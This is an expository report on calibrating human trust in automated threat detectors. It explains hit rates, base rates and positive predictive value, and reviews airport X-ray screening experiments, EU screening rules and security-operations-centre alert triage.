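# Calibrating Operator and Public Trust in Automated Threat Detection

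## How reliable an alarm is, and what it means to trust it correctly

An automated threat detector is a device or program that examines people, objects, places or data and raises an alarm when it finds signs of danger. Airports use them to look for explosives in luggage, companies for intruders in their networks, and police forces for wanted people in crowds. Some schools have cameras that look for guns, and governments run systems that warn whole regions of an earthquake or a missile. None of these detectors is always right. Usually a trained operator, or someone who has just received a warning on their phone, still has to decide what to do about the alarm.

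Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a detector to how reliable it is in the situation at hand. Over-reliance means following a detector's alarms, or relying on the absence of one, more than its reliability warrants, while under-trust means discounting or ignoring the detector more than is warranted. Ergonomics researchers, who study people at work with machines, have pursued calibrated trust since the 1980s, according to *How Much Trust is Enough* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026). Judging whether someone's trust is calibrated requires knowing how reliable the detector is, and the same detector can look excellent by one measure and poor by another.

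### Four outcomes and a movable threshold

A detector that can only raise an alarm or stay silent has four possible outcomes. An alarm is a hit if the threat is real and a false alarm if the case is harmless. Silence is a miss if the threat is real and a correct rejection if the case is harmless. Developers usually summarise these outcomes with the hit rate (the share of real threats that trigger an alarm) and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that trigger one).

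The two rates rise and fall together. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) explains why using signal detection theory, which assumes that a detector or human inspector reduces each case to a single quantity of evidence. Threats produce more evidence on average than harmless cases, but the two groups overlap, so some harmless bags look more suspicious than some dangerous ones. The detector raises an alarm whenever the evidence passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless cases.

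What the threshold cannot change is how far apart the two groups lie. The usual measure of that distance is sensitivity, written d':

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. A detector that guesses at random has a d' of 0. One with 90% hits and 6% false alarms has a d' of about 2.8. Lowering its threshold until it catches 99% of threats raises the false alarm rate to about 30%. Raising the threshold until the false alarm rate is 1% reduces the hit rate to about 70%. Improving one rate without worsening the other requires a detector with a larger d'.

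Designers of safety systems tend to set alarm thresholds very low so that the systems miss as little as possible. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, describe this "fail-safe approach," in which most alarms turn out to be false.

The formula for d' assumes that the evidence from threats varies as much as the evidence from harmless cases, which may not hold for X-ray screening. When Sterchi and colleagues told 31 airport officers to flag X-ray images more readily, the officers' d' fell, although the instruction should have changed only their threshold. Confidence ratings from another 124 officers also suggested unequal variation, possibly because some prohibited items are much harder to see than others. The researchers recommend reporting d' alongside a variant that allows for unequal variation. If d' is reported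 alone, a difference between two groups of screeners may reflect caution as much as skill.

### What one alarm is worth

A person facing an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real. That depends partly on the base rate, the share of real threats among everything the detector examines. The hit rate, the false alarm rate and d' all leave this out. In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, a paper for managers of American defence and security programmes, Cazares (2015) explains that developers ask how many threats set off an alarm, while operators ask what share of alarms are real threats, a figure called the positive predictive value, or PPV.

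It follows from the other three quantities in a few steps. Call the base rate b, the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F, and let the detector examine N cases. Of these, N × b are threats, and they set off N × b × H alarms. The remaining N × (1 − b) cases are harmless, and they set off N × (1 − b) × F alarms. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms removes N:

PPV = (b × H) / (b × H + (1 − b) × F)

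The table works this through for the detector with 90% hits and 6% false alarms, over a million cases at two base rates.

| | Base rate 12% | Base rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 120,000 | 100 |
| Hits | 108,000 | 90 |
| Misses | 12,000 | 10 |
| False alarms | 52,800 | 59,994 |
| Correct rejections | 827,200 | 939,906 |
| PPV | about 67% | about 0.15% |

Both columns describe the same detector at different base rates. Two in three alarms are real when the base rate is 12%, but at 1 in 10,000 an operator would go through about 667 false alarms for every real one. An alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by 15 (the 90% hit rate divided by the 6% false alarm rate) at any base rate, so a very small chance of a threat remains small after an alarm. For half of the alarms to be real at 1 in 10,000, with the hit rate still at 90%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 6%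 to about 0.009%. Silence is more reliable at the lower base rate. A threat is present in about 1.4% of silences when the base rate is 12%, but in only about one in 94,000 when it is 1 in 10,000.

At the lower base rate, 99.85% of alarms are false, but a "6% false alarm rate" is easily misread as meaning that only 6% are. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (2026), a review of software that monitors for harmful side effects of medicines, warns against the same confusion and recommends reporting PPV, prevalence and the expected number of false alerts. Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide, because where one case in 10,000 is a threat, a system that never raises an alarm is right 99.99% of the time.

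A detector with a low PPV can still be useful, because its alarms can prompt a second test. Cazares gives an invented example of cargo screening in which 10,100 items include 100 threats. The first scanner, with 90% hits and 5% false alarms, flags 590 items, of which 90 are threats, a PPV of 15%. A second scanner then examines only those 590. It flags 88 of the 90 threats and 25 of the 500 harmless items, which raises the PPV to 78%. Its false alarm rate is also 5%, and most of the gain comes from the higher base rate, since threats make up 15% of the items it examines, compared with 1% of the original cargo. However, the second scanner misses two threats that the first one caught, and the calculation assumes that harmless items flagged by the first scanner are no more likely than others to be flagged by the second.

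### Why laboratory results may not carry over

Base rates in experiments are far higher than in most security work. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, half of the products were faulty. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) put a forbidden item in 30% of the bags shown to students. An aid that Zhou describes as 90% reliable raised 34 alarms per 100 bags, and 27 of them were real, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 79%. If only 1 in 10,000 bags held a forbidden item, an aid that detected 90% of those items and raised false alarms on 10% of the other bags would have a PPV of about 0.09%.

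Experimenters have a practical reason for making threats common. With one threat per 10,000 cases, only about one in fifty sessions of 200 decisions would contain a threat, leaving almost no hits or misses to count. But when threats are common, people learn quickly that alarms are often real, while an operator in the field may work for months without seeing a real one. People also report targets less often when targets are rare, with fewer hits and fewer false alarms, according to earlier baggage experiments that Sterchi and colleagues review.

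The participants differ too, since most are students playing for points. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), an experiment on a mine-detection aid, acknowledges that novices may mistake the aid's false alarms for hits, an error trained sonar operators would spot. Laboratory work is therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect, such as fewer responses as PPV falls, than for its size at an airport or in a control room.

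### Trust, compliance and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much of the later literature builds on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. This attitude guides what the person does but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that using it takes more effort than it saves. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and their dependence on it, and found that the correlation between the two across people was on average quite low.

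To describe how people act on a detector's output, researchers mostly use a distinction from Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is acting as the detector advises when it raises an alarm, and reliance is treating its silence as a sign that all is well. Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had already suggested this distinction. The students in it adjusted only partly to how valid a warning was and kept responding to worthless warnings until the end.

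The distinction matters because compliance should depend on the PPV, while reliance should depend on the share of silences that are correct. For the detector in the table, at 1 in 10,000, a well-informed operator would doubt nearly every alarm and accept nearly every silence, which is hard to describe as either trusting or distrusting the machine. It is less certain that people separate the two behaviours in practice. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, cite several studies in which false alarms mainly reduced compliance and others in which they also reduced reliance.

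The cry-wolf effect is a weaker or slower response to alarms after many false ones. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, people responded quickly when the share of alarms that were true (the positive predictive value, or PPV) was 0.39 or higher, but clearly more slowly when it was 0.25. The effect does not appear in every study. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026) reports that participants ignored warning sounds under both high and low reliability, and mentions driving-simulator studies in which compliance changed little when false alarm rates changed.

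Automation bias means trusting a machine too much. People may favour its advice over contrary evidence, which is excessive compliance, or fail to look for threats because it has raised no alarm, which is excessive reliance.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined two broader terms, misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or under-using it. They argued that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore the base rate when they weigh false alarms against misses. Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the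 benefit.

Both errors can occur in the same experiment. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort faulty products from intact ones, with help from an aid that was either better or worse than the students at telling them apart. The students relied too little on the better aid, and they used the worse one when they would have done better to ignore it. A general tendency to trust or distrust machines cannot explain both results.

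Lee and See describe good trust with three properties: calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between trust and capability. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A guard who trusts a detector with a PPV of 67% about as much as one with a PPV of 0.15% has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. This matters in threat detection because how much an alarm should be believed depends on where and when it sounds, even if the scanner is unchanged. An alarm at a gate where police expect an attacker deserves more belief than one from the same model of scanner on an ordinary morning.

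### When ignoring an alarm is the right choice

Knowing how likely an alarm is to be real does not yet tell a person whether to act on it. That also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, c the cost of acting on a false alarm, and L the cost of ignoring a real threat, each compared with having done the right thing. Acting carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, and ignoring carries an expected cost of p × L. Acting is cheaper when

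(1 − p) × c < p × L

and adding p × c to both sides and dividing by c + L gives

p > c / (c + L)

The right-hand side is the response threshold, the probability of a real threat above which acting on an alarm is better than ignoring it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed threat is a hundred times as bad as a wasted response, it is about 1%. An operator who knows only that the alarm sounded should use the PPV as p. For the detector in the table, at 1 in 10,000, answering every alarm is worthwhile only if a missed threat is worse than about 667 wasted responses. People whom the two mistakes affect differently will reach different thresholds for the same alarm.

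Experiments by Manzey and colleagues show that a low response rate can be misleading. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers, and they could not check whether it was right. The alarm had 80% hits and 40% false alarms, and the researchers varied the base rate so that five groups worked with PPVs from 0.1 to 0.9. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so the response threshold was a PPV of 0.5. By the second block of trials, the group with a PPV of 0.1 answered only about 16% of alarms. Those students were still answering too many, since ignoring every alarm would have been right nine times in ten, even though their low response rate looks like a severe cry-wolf effect.

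Of the 35 students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms and three answered every one. The other 16 mixed their responses, and some of them answered roughly as often as alarms were real, which psychologists call probability matching. This feels like a sensible compromise but scores badly. At a PPV of 0.3, the students who mixed answered 47% of alarms on average. Answering that many at random would make about 51% of decisions correct, while ignoring every alarm would make 70% correct. Ignoring alarms also freed time for a second task that ran alongside them, and students in the three groups with lower PPVs completed more of it.

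The lesson from that experiment is limited because the students could neither tell one alarm from another nor check whether an alarm was true. An operator who can see the bag or the camera image has a separate p for each alarm, so answering some and dismissing others may be right. Checking also usually takes far fewer resources than a full response. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 unit to a closer look, 10,000 to an evacuation and a million to a missed bomb. Looking is then worthwhile when the probability of a bomb is above about 0.0001%, and evacuating when it is above about 1%. At a PPV of 0.15%, an operator should look into every alarm but not evacuate without further evidence. When Manzey and colleagues let other participants check alarms against the underlying data, the cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically. It stayed small when checking took more effort, though the demands of an additional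 task changed the result.

### What studies of calibration measure

If ignoring most alarms can be correct, a count of ignored alarms cannot show under-trust on its own. Wider research on trust in AI has the same problem. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but researchers measure them in largely the same way. A typical study varies how trustworthy a system is, counts how often participants follow it, and treats the count as a finding about trust. Participants may follow the advice because they trust it, because they are busy, or because they have no better idea. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (2016) defends the terms compliance and reliance because they describe observable behavior without implying a particular state of mind. The same review notes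 that an inappropriate level of either can be read as misuse or disuse.

Questionnaires have the opposite weakness. Beltrão and colleagues surveyed 711 people who had watched a short video about police use of facial recognition. They propose treating the answer "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible overtrust, but stress that scores need interpretation in context. That may be prudent, but the scale does not compare people's trust with how often the system is right, so it cannot show whether the trust is misplaced.

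Benk and Sokol's deeper objection is that calibration assumes that someone knows the correct answer, that the standard for judging the system stays fixed, and that the options and goals are settled in advance. They accept the idea for well-defined problems but think researchers have stretched it too far beyond them, in fields including law enforcement. Threat detection is closer to a well-defined problem than most tasks on which AI gives advice, since a bag either contains a bomb or does not, and someone can open it. But the fit is only partial, because nobody opens the bags that pass without an alarm, so many misses are never discovered and the base rate remains an estimate. The value of L is also a guess, about a disaster that has not happened. And someone must decide whether an alarm should lead to a second look, a search or an armed response before anyone can say what trusting it correctly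 would involve.

The strength of a finding depends on what the researchers recorded. Response rates are evidence of compliance and questionnaires are evidence of attitude, but to call either one over-reliance or under-trust, researchers also need the positive predictive value (PPV) that people faced and some account of the consequences of responding or not responding. Experimenters can set both in advance, but investigators of a real incident usually have to estimate them afterwards, often from records that count alarms but not missed threats.

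## Airport screeners and explosives detectors

At an airport security checkpoint, an X-ray machine makes a coloured image of each cabin bag, and a trained screener searches the image for guns, knives and bombs. Many machines also have an explosives detector, which draws a red frame around any material that might be explosive, judging by its density and composition. Researchers have tested several hundred professional screeners with simulated versions of this aid.

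### What happens after an alarm

Some airports use on-screen alarm resolution, in which the screener examines the framed area and decides whether it shows a threat, often within 15 seconds. If the screener clears the bag, it goes back to the passenger; otherwise it goes to secondary search, where another screener opens it or tests it for traces of explosive. Other airports use automated decision, in which every bag with an explosives alarm goes to secondary search, whatever the first screener thinks.

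Detectors that view a bag from more than one angle catch 75–90% of explosives and raise false alarms on 6–20% of other bags, according to *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025). Real bombs are extremely rare, so airports project stored images of threats into the X-ray images of real bags, and testers carry simulated bombs through checkpoints. Even counting these, only 1–2% of the images screeners see contain explosives, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre that also supplies training software to airports. At a base rate of 1%, a detector with an 86% hit rate and a 20% false alarm rate has a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 4%, and its PPV for real bombs alone is far lower.

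Screeners need more help detecting bare explosives than complete bombs. A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually joined by wires, and trained screeners learn to recognise these parts. A bare explosive is only the charge, which often looks like a harmless lump of organic material. It is still dangerous because someone could add the other parts after passing the checkpoint.

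### Half of the correct alarms ignored

In 2020 David Huegli, Sarah Merks and Adrian Schwaninger reported an experiment in which 122 professional screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives in simulated cabin baggage. The researchers compared unaided screening with screening aided by each of three simulated detectors. Huegli also describes the experiment in CASRA's newsletter.

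One detector resembled the multi-view systems then in use. Another had a much lower false alarm rate but missed more explosives. The third represented a policy of using the standard detector on only a quarter of bags, chosen partly by passenger and flight risk. That policy cuts hits and false alarms by the same proportion, so it leaves the positive predictive value (PPV) unchanged.

| | Standard detector | Fewer false alarms | Active on a quarter of bags |
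|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| d' | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy | about 80% | about 92% | about 89% |
| PPV | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Alarms that screeners followed | 28% | 48% | 32% |

The values for d' and accuracy follow from the published rates, if explosives appeared in about 8.5% of the images, as the PPVs imply.

Accuracy is again a poor measure of both how useful these detectors were and how screeners treated them. The detector that found 21% of explosives had higher accuracy than the one that found 86% because it raised fewer false alarms. Few images contained explosives, so reducing the false alarm rate from 20% to 5% added about 14 percentage points to accuracy, while cutting the hit rate from 86% to 21% removed only five or six.

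Compliance rose with the PPV instead. Screeners followed similar shares of alarms from the two detectors with a PPV of 0.3, although one was considerably more accurate than the other. A detector's potential benefit depended on its d' and on how well screeners performed without it. Screeners found 79–88% of complete bombs whichever detector they had, including the one that flagged only 21% of explosives. They were less confident about bare explosives, and the two detectors with a d' of 1.9 greatly helped them with these.

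Even so, screeners using the standard detector ignored about half of its correct alarms on bare explosives. They found more explosives than they would have unaided, but fewer than the detector flagged. CASRA interprets the ignored alarms as a strong cry-wolf effect.

Compliance can match PPV whether trust is well or poorly calibrated. At a PPV of 0.3, a screener who judged every alarm correctly would follow 30% of alarms, and so would one who picked 30% at random. The screeners in this experiment were between these two, since they followed correct alarms more often than false ones. The number of explosives they let through is better evidence of under-trust. A search takes a few minutes and a missed explosive could destroy an aircraft, so at a PPV of 0.3 they should have searched after every alarm.

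Dismissing alarms also had an operational benefit. Screeners cleared most of the standard detector's false alarms, and their own false alarm rate rose only slightly above the unaided level. Some countries use on-screen resolution because it avoids many unnecessary searches.

### Bombs inside laptops

Some airports with explosives detectors let passengers leave laptops in their bags, which speeds up the queue but makes the images harder to read. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested how this affects screeners' use of the detector. They hid bombs, guns and knives in laptops and other electrical goods, such as kettles. One group of screeners saw the devices in trays and had no detector. A second group saw them in trays and had a detector, and a third saw them inside packed bags and had a detector.

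The researchers analysed results from 98 screeners. For screeners who had the detector, it flagged 12 of 16 bombs (a hit rate of 75%) and 34 harmless images (a false alarm rate of 9%). Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged images that contained a bomb, was therefore about 26%.

| Screeners using the detector | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms ignored | 42% | 54% |
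| False alarms dismissed | 87% | 92% |
| Bombs missed when the detector was silent | 60% | 82% |
| Harmless images cleared when the detector was silent | 91% | 97% |

When the devices were in trays, the detector helped screeners find more bombs than the unaided group, but it nearly doubled their false alarm rate. Their detection rate was still about 25 percentage points below the detector's. When the devices were in bags, the gap grew to about 35 points.

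Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners both under-trusted and over-relied on the same detector. The screeners ignored many correct alarms and missed most of the bombs that the detector failed to flag. Both errors were more common with devices in bags. A screener who cannot recognise a bomb inside a laptop has little basis for confirming a correct alarm and no visible reason to doubt the detector when it does not raise one.

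The evidence for over-reliance is weaker than the evidence for ignored alarms. No group examined devices in packed bags without the detector, so the experiment cannot show how many of those bombs screeners would have missed anyway. Some may have stopped looking because there was no red frame, while others may have searched carefully and seen nothing. The group with devices in bags was also less inclined to report a threat in any kind of image, including those with false alarms. That pattern could come from difficult images as easily as from greater trust in the detector when it raised no alarm. Each screener also saw only four bombs that the detector had missed.

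Relying on the detector when it gave no alarm was also reasonable most of the time. Four of the 338 images without an alarm (about 1.2%) contained a bomb, and real bombs are far rarer at an airport. Among the 59 screeners who completed a trust questionnaire, trust did not correlate significantly with either compliance (r = −0.11) or reliance (r = 0.14).

### When the red frame is in the wrong place

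A miscue is an alarm that marks a harmless object when a real threat is elsewhere in the same image. An explosives detector may produce one when a bag contains a gun or knife, which it was not designed to find. In a 2025 experiment, Huegli and colleagues examined whether miscues lead screeners to miss these weapons.

The researchers tested 112 screeners from one airport and analysed the results of 99, after excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six with incomplete results. Each screener judged 534 images, of which 12% contained bombs, 6% guns and 6% knives. The researchers told the screeners the detector's hit and false alarm rates and gave them 66 practice images with feedback.

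Every screener had a detector that flagged 48 of 64 bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms, so its PPV for bombs was 60% in all three groups. The groups differed in which bags set off the wrong alarms. In the false-alarm group, all 32 were on harmless bags. In the miscue group, 16 were on bags with guns and 16 on bags with knives. In the mixed group, 16 were on harmless bags, eight on bags with guns and eight on bags with knives.

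Screeners in the miscue and mixed groups missed more knives than the false-alarm group, by about eight percentage points. For guns, which are larger and vary less in shape, the mixed group found fewer than the false-alarm group, but the miscue group did not differ significantly from it. The detector's errors did not significantly affect bomb detection, with hit rates of 93% in the false-alarm group, 92% in the miscue group and 90% in the mixed group.

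The researchers report effect sizes as partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in results a factor accounts for after the other factors are set aside. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. For finding guns and knives, the value was 0.05 for the type of detector error and 0.04 for its interaction with the type of weapon. These effects are modest, but an eight-point drop in finding knives is a substantial security risk.

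The average may also understate the effect on the affected bags. In the miscue group, only half of the knives were in images with a miscue. If the whole eight-point loss came from those images, the miss rate for knives in them was about 16 points higher. The mixed group did no better with knives, although it saw half as many miscues. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the miscue group learned to look for another weapon whenever it judged an alarm wrong. The mixed group could not use that clue reliably, because half of its wrong alarms were on harmless bags.

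The clue would be almost useless at an airport, since most bags with wrong alarms contain no weapon. The researchers expect a miscue to do more harm there because threats are much rarer, but miscues would also be much less common than in the experiment. Earlier studies of radiologists, and of students searching greyscale baggage images, found larger effects than this one, and the coloured images may have made the screeners' task easier.

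Screeners followed the detector's correct alarms far more often than its wrong ones (partial eta squared = 0.97), so they were not simply accepting whatever it marked. Their trust ratings for the detector were low, averaging 2.9 out of 7 in the false-alarm group and 3.0 in the other two. These averages did not differ significantly, even though the miscues affected how many knives the screeners found.

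Low trust therefore did not prevent the harm from miscues. A red frame suggests that part of an image contains an explosive, and a screener can reject that suggestion after the frame has already drawn attention away from the rest of the bag. For example, if the detector frames a piece of cheese in a bag that also contains a knife, the screener may correctly decide that the cheese is harmless and clear the bag without searching the rest. If the framed object is a bare explosive that looks like cheese, the same readiness to dismiss alarms lets it through.

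Making screeners more sceptical could lead them to ignore more correct alarms without making them search the rest of the image. The idea that screeners stop searching too early is still a hypothesis, because the researchers did not track screeners' eye movements and response times did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Sending every alarmed bag to secondary search

The laptop and miscue studies both recommend sending every bag with an explosives alarm to secondary search. An airport can clearly instruct screeners to do this, or it can use automated decision, which takes the choice away from them. An instruction requires less change to the checkpoint, but it still depends on screeners sending bags that look harmless to them for a search, perhaps hundreds of times without finding a bomb.

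Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared automated decision with on-screen resolution and unaided screening in two experiments at two international airports. Automated decision gave the best detection but slightly more false alarms, which the researchers considered acceptable for airport operations. With a detector, experienced screeners got better only at finding bare explosives, while those with less than a year in the job also got better at finding complete bombs.

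The evidence for instructions is less direct. CASRA cites earlier research suggesting that instructions reduce the cry-wolf effect, and recommends them whenever the PPV is below 0.5. But the 2020, 2022 and 2025 experiments did not test such an instruction. Those experiments and the 2018 ones all come from overlapping teams that include Schwaninger, who chairs CASRA, so a study by an unconnected group would add more than another study with the same simulator.

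Either remedy increases the number of searches. If screeners obey the instruction, it leads to as many searches as automated decision. With a 20% false alarm rate, about 200 of every 1,000 harmless bags would go to secondary search, which CASRA calls impractical. With a 6% rate, about 60 would. Searching takes staff away from other work, and once bags begin to pile up, the whole queue slows down.

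Yanik Sterchi and Schwaninger used a computer simulation in 2015 to estimate how many alarms a checkpoint could handle. They varied the detector's false alarm rate, the screeners' experience and the time needed to test a bag for explosive traces. CASRA's *Science & Security March 2018* (2018) reports that they simulated an hour of screening 200 times under each of 192 conditions. The results suggested that a checkpoint could test every bag that set off an alarm, without slowing passengers down or adding staff, if the detector falsely flagged about 5% of harmless bags.

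An airport with an older detector could reach a 5% false alarm rate by raising the alarm threshold, and the resulting loss of hits may be smaller than it first appears. In the 2020 experiment, the standard detector flagged 86% of explosives, but screeners ignored about half of its correct alarms on bare ones. If the detector flagged bare explosives as often as others, only about 43% of them would go to secondary search after an alarm. A detector with a 60% hit rate would send 60% if its alarms triggered the search automatically. Neither figure includes explosives that screeners notice without an alarm.

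Newer scanners based on computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image of the bag, should make this compromise less necessary. Huegli and colleagues expect hit rates of 80% or more with false alarm rates of 5% or less. But at a base rate of 1%, a detector that just met those figures would still have a PPV of only about 14%. Screeners who resolved its alarms on screen would see far fewer false alarms, but most alarms would still be false.

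Secondary search does not always solve the problem of miscues. A test for explosive traces can show that a framed object is harmless without revealing a knife elsewhere in the bag. To find the knife, someone must open the bag or examine the whole X-ray image. The researchers also want screeners to keep checking images that trigger no alarm, because detectors miss some bombs that people can recognise.

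### Rules and equipment in 2025 and 2026

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires airports to screen a bag again by an additional method after most explosives detector alarms. Screeners may resolve an alarm from the on-screen image only if the airport installed the detector before 1 July 2023 and uses it without software for detecting other prohibited items. If the screener cannot identify the object, the bag still needs another check. The regulation does not specify whether a machine or a person must send the bag to be searched, so airports may automate that step or instruct screeners to do it.

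The European Commission amended the wider aviation security rules in May 2025, but the changes described in its *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026) mainly concern cargo, staff training and routine equipment testing. The report also describes continuing work on a new security baseline that would make fuller use of technology. As of July 2026, a European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) list of tested equipment included explosives detectors that meet the older C2 standard as well as ones that meet C3.

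Airports are also beginning to use software that detects guns, knives and other prohibited items. Unlike explosives detectors, which look for density and material, this software uses neural networks that also recognise shapes. In July 2026, ECAC's list of automated prohibited items detection systems (2026) contained products from two developers, SeeTrue (first listed in January) and Smiths Detection (first listed in April). Both products meet Standard 1, one of three in the EU rules, but the list gives no hit rates or false alarm rates to help an airport judge how far to trust them.

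Under EU law, screeners may resolve alarms for guns and knives, unlike most explosives alarms, on screen and without an additional search if they are satisfied that the bag contains no prohibited item. This lets them catch the software's false alarms, but they may also dismiss correct ones. Evidence about the cry-wolf effect with explosives detectors is therefore relevant to weapon detectors too, although guns and knives are usually easier to confirm by eye than bare explosives.

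The European Commission requires either a screener or approved prohibited-items software to examine each image from an explosives detector. An airport that uses the software can therefore show screeners only the images on which the software or the explosives detector raises an alarm. SeeTrue calls this "Image on Alarm Only," and Smiths Detection (2026) says its certification clears the way for the same practice. Screeners would have fewer images to inspect, and passengers might wait less. But if both the software and the detector missed a threat, no screener would see the image.

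This conflicts with the advice from the Huegli experiments that screeners should continue to look for bombs in every image. How much protection an airport would lose depends on how many bombs screeners can find without an alarm. In the 2025 experiment, the detector flagged 75% of bombs, while screeners using it found 90–93%, so they must have found many that it missed. In the laptop experiment, screeners found only 18% of the unflagged bombs when the laptops were in bags. Removing the screener would therefore reduce protection more against ordinary bombs than against ones hidden in electronics, unless the prohibited-items software could find them too.

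Screeners also need to know the limits of weapon-detection software. Researchers at the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland (FHNW), who are supporting the software's introduction at Swiss airports, found that it helped screeners detect prohibited items faster and more accurately. According to FHNW's *Artificial intelligence for more efficient airport security checks* (2024), the improvement applied only to the kinds of items in the software's training data, which were knives, firearms and sharp tools. The systems they tested did not yet detect pepper spray. The researchers advise airports to tell screeners about such gaps and train them with examples, but screeners can act on that knowledge only if they see the image.

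## Cybersecurity analysts and automated alerts

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Its software reads records of activity on the network and individual machines, and raises an alert when something matches a sign of danger. Analysts then triage the alerts, sorting them into those to dismiss, investigate or escalate. Unlike an airport screener, who can have a bag opened to check a doubtful alarm, a SOC analyst has to work out from records what a machine did and why, and thousands of new alerts may arrive every day.

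### One alert, from rule to response

At 3:44 a.m. on 10 November 2021, a server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds. Security staff call this scanning, and attackers do it to find vulnerable machines. The centre's network monitoring program had a rule for scanning, so it raised an alert. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the incident from the centre's logs.

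In most SOCs, such an alert goes to a SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers alerts and records from many tools and can combine related ones. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes the hierarchy of analysts in many SOCs. Tier 1 analysts check alerts first and escalate any case beyond their skill or responsibility. Tier 2 analysts work out which systems an attack has reached and may block traffic or disable an account.

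*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), an interview study, reports that the initial check depends heavily on local knowledge. Analysts ask whether the activity is continuing, which programs were running on the machine and whether anyone has recently changed the system. If the NCSA alert had come from one of the centre's own vulnerability scanners, which search for weak points so that staff can fix them, an analyst could have dismissed it. Those scanners set off 194,518 alerts between December 2020 and July 2022.

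An intruder had entered this server's database two minutes before the alert, through a username that had no password. The server was not a scanner, but the intruder then used it to scan other machines and guess their passwords, which set off about 1,100 alerts in all. At 7:11 an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off.

The timeline does not show whether someone saw the first alert and doubted it, or whether nobody looked at it for nearly three and a half hours. Staffing could explain the delay as well as distrust. The SOC operates around the clock, but more analysts work during the day, when they discovered most of the centre's attacks, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning.

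The break-in itself set off no alert. About a month earlier, the same intruder had scanned the centre on five separate days, and each scan had raised an alert. Scans are so common there that five more did not stand out.

### Why so much harmless activity looks suspicious

Many detectors look for signatures of known attacks, such as a particular internet address or piece of text. An anomaly detector instead flags activity that departs from a statistical model of normal activity. It can catch attacks that nobody has described yet, but most unusual activity on a network has an innocent cause.

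Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues about several such cases. One team saw a flood of unfamiliar traffic and eventually traced it to a new security tool that coworkers had installed without telling them. Another investigated a large outgoing connection from a customer to a different company and found that the customer had just bought that company. A third was puzzled by a customer whose network went silent on Fridays, until the team took account of the local working week. One lead analyst doubted that machine learning would solve the problem, because people do not do the same things every day.

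Raising the alarm threshold would remove some of these alerts, but many attacks look fairly normal too. In seven of the 11 successful attacks that NCSA recorded between 2018 and 2022, the intruder used an existing user's account. The centre's researchers log in from all over the world, so a connection from an unexpected country is weak evidence of an intruder.

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector has a low positive predictive value (PPV). In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) credit the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson with making this argument about intrusion detection, and consider the effect a main cause of alert fatigue today.

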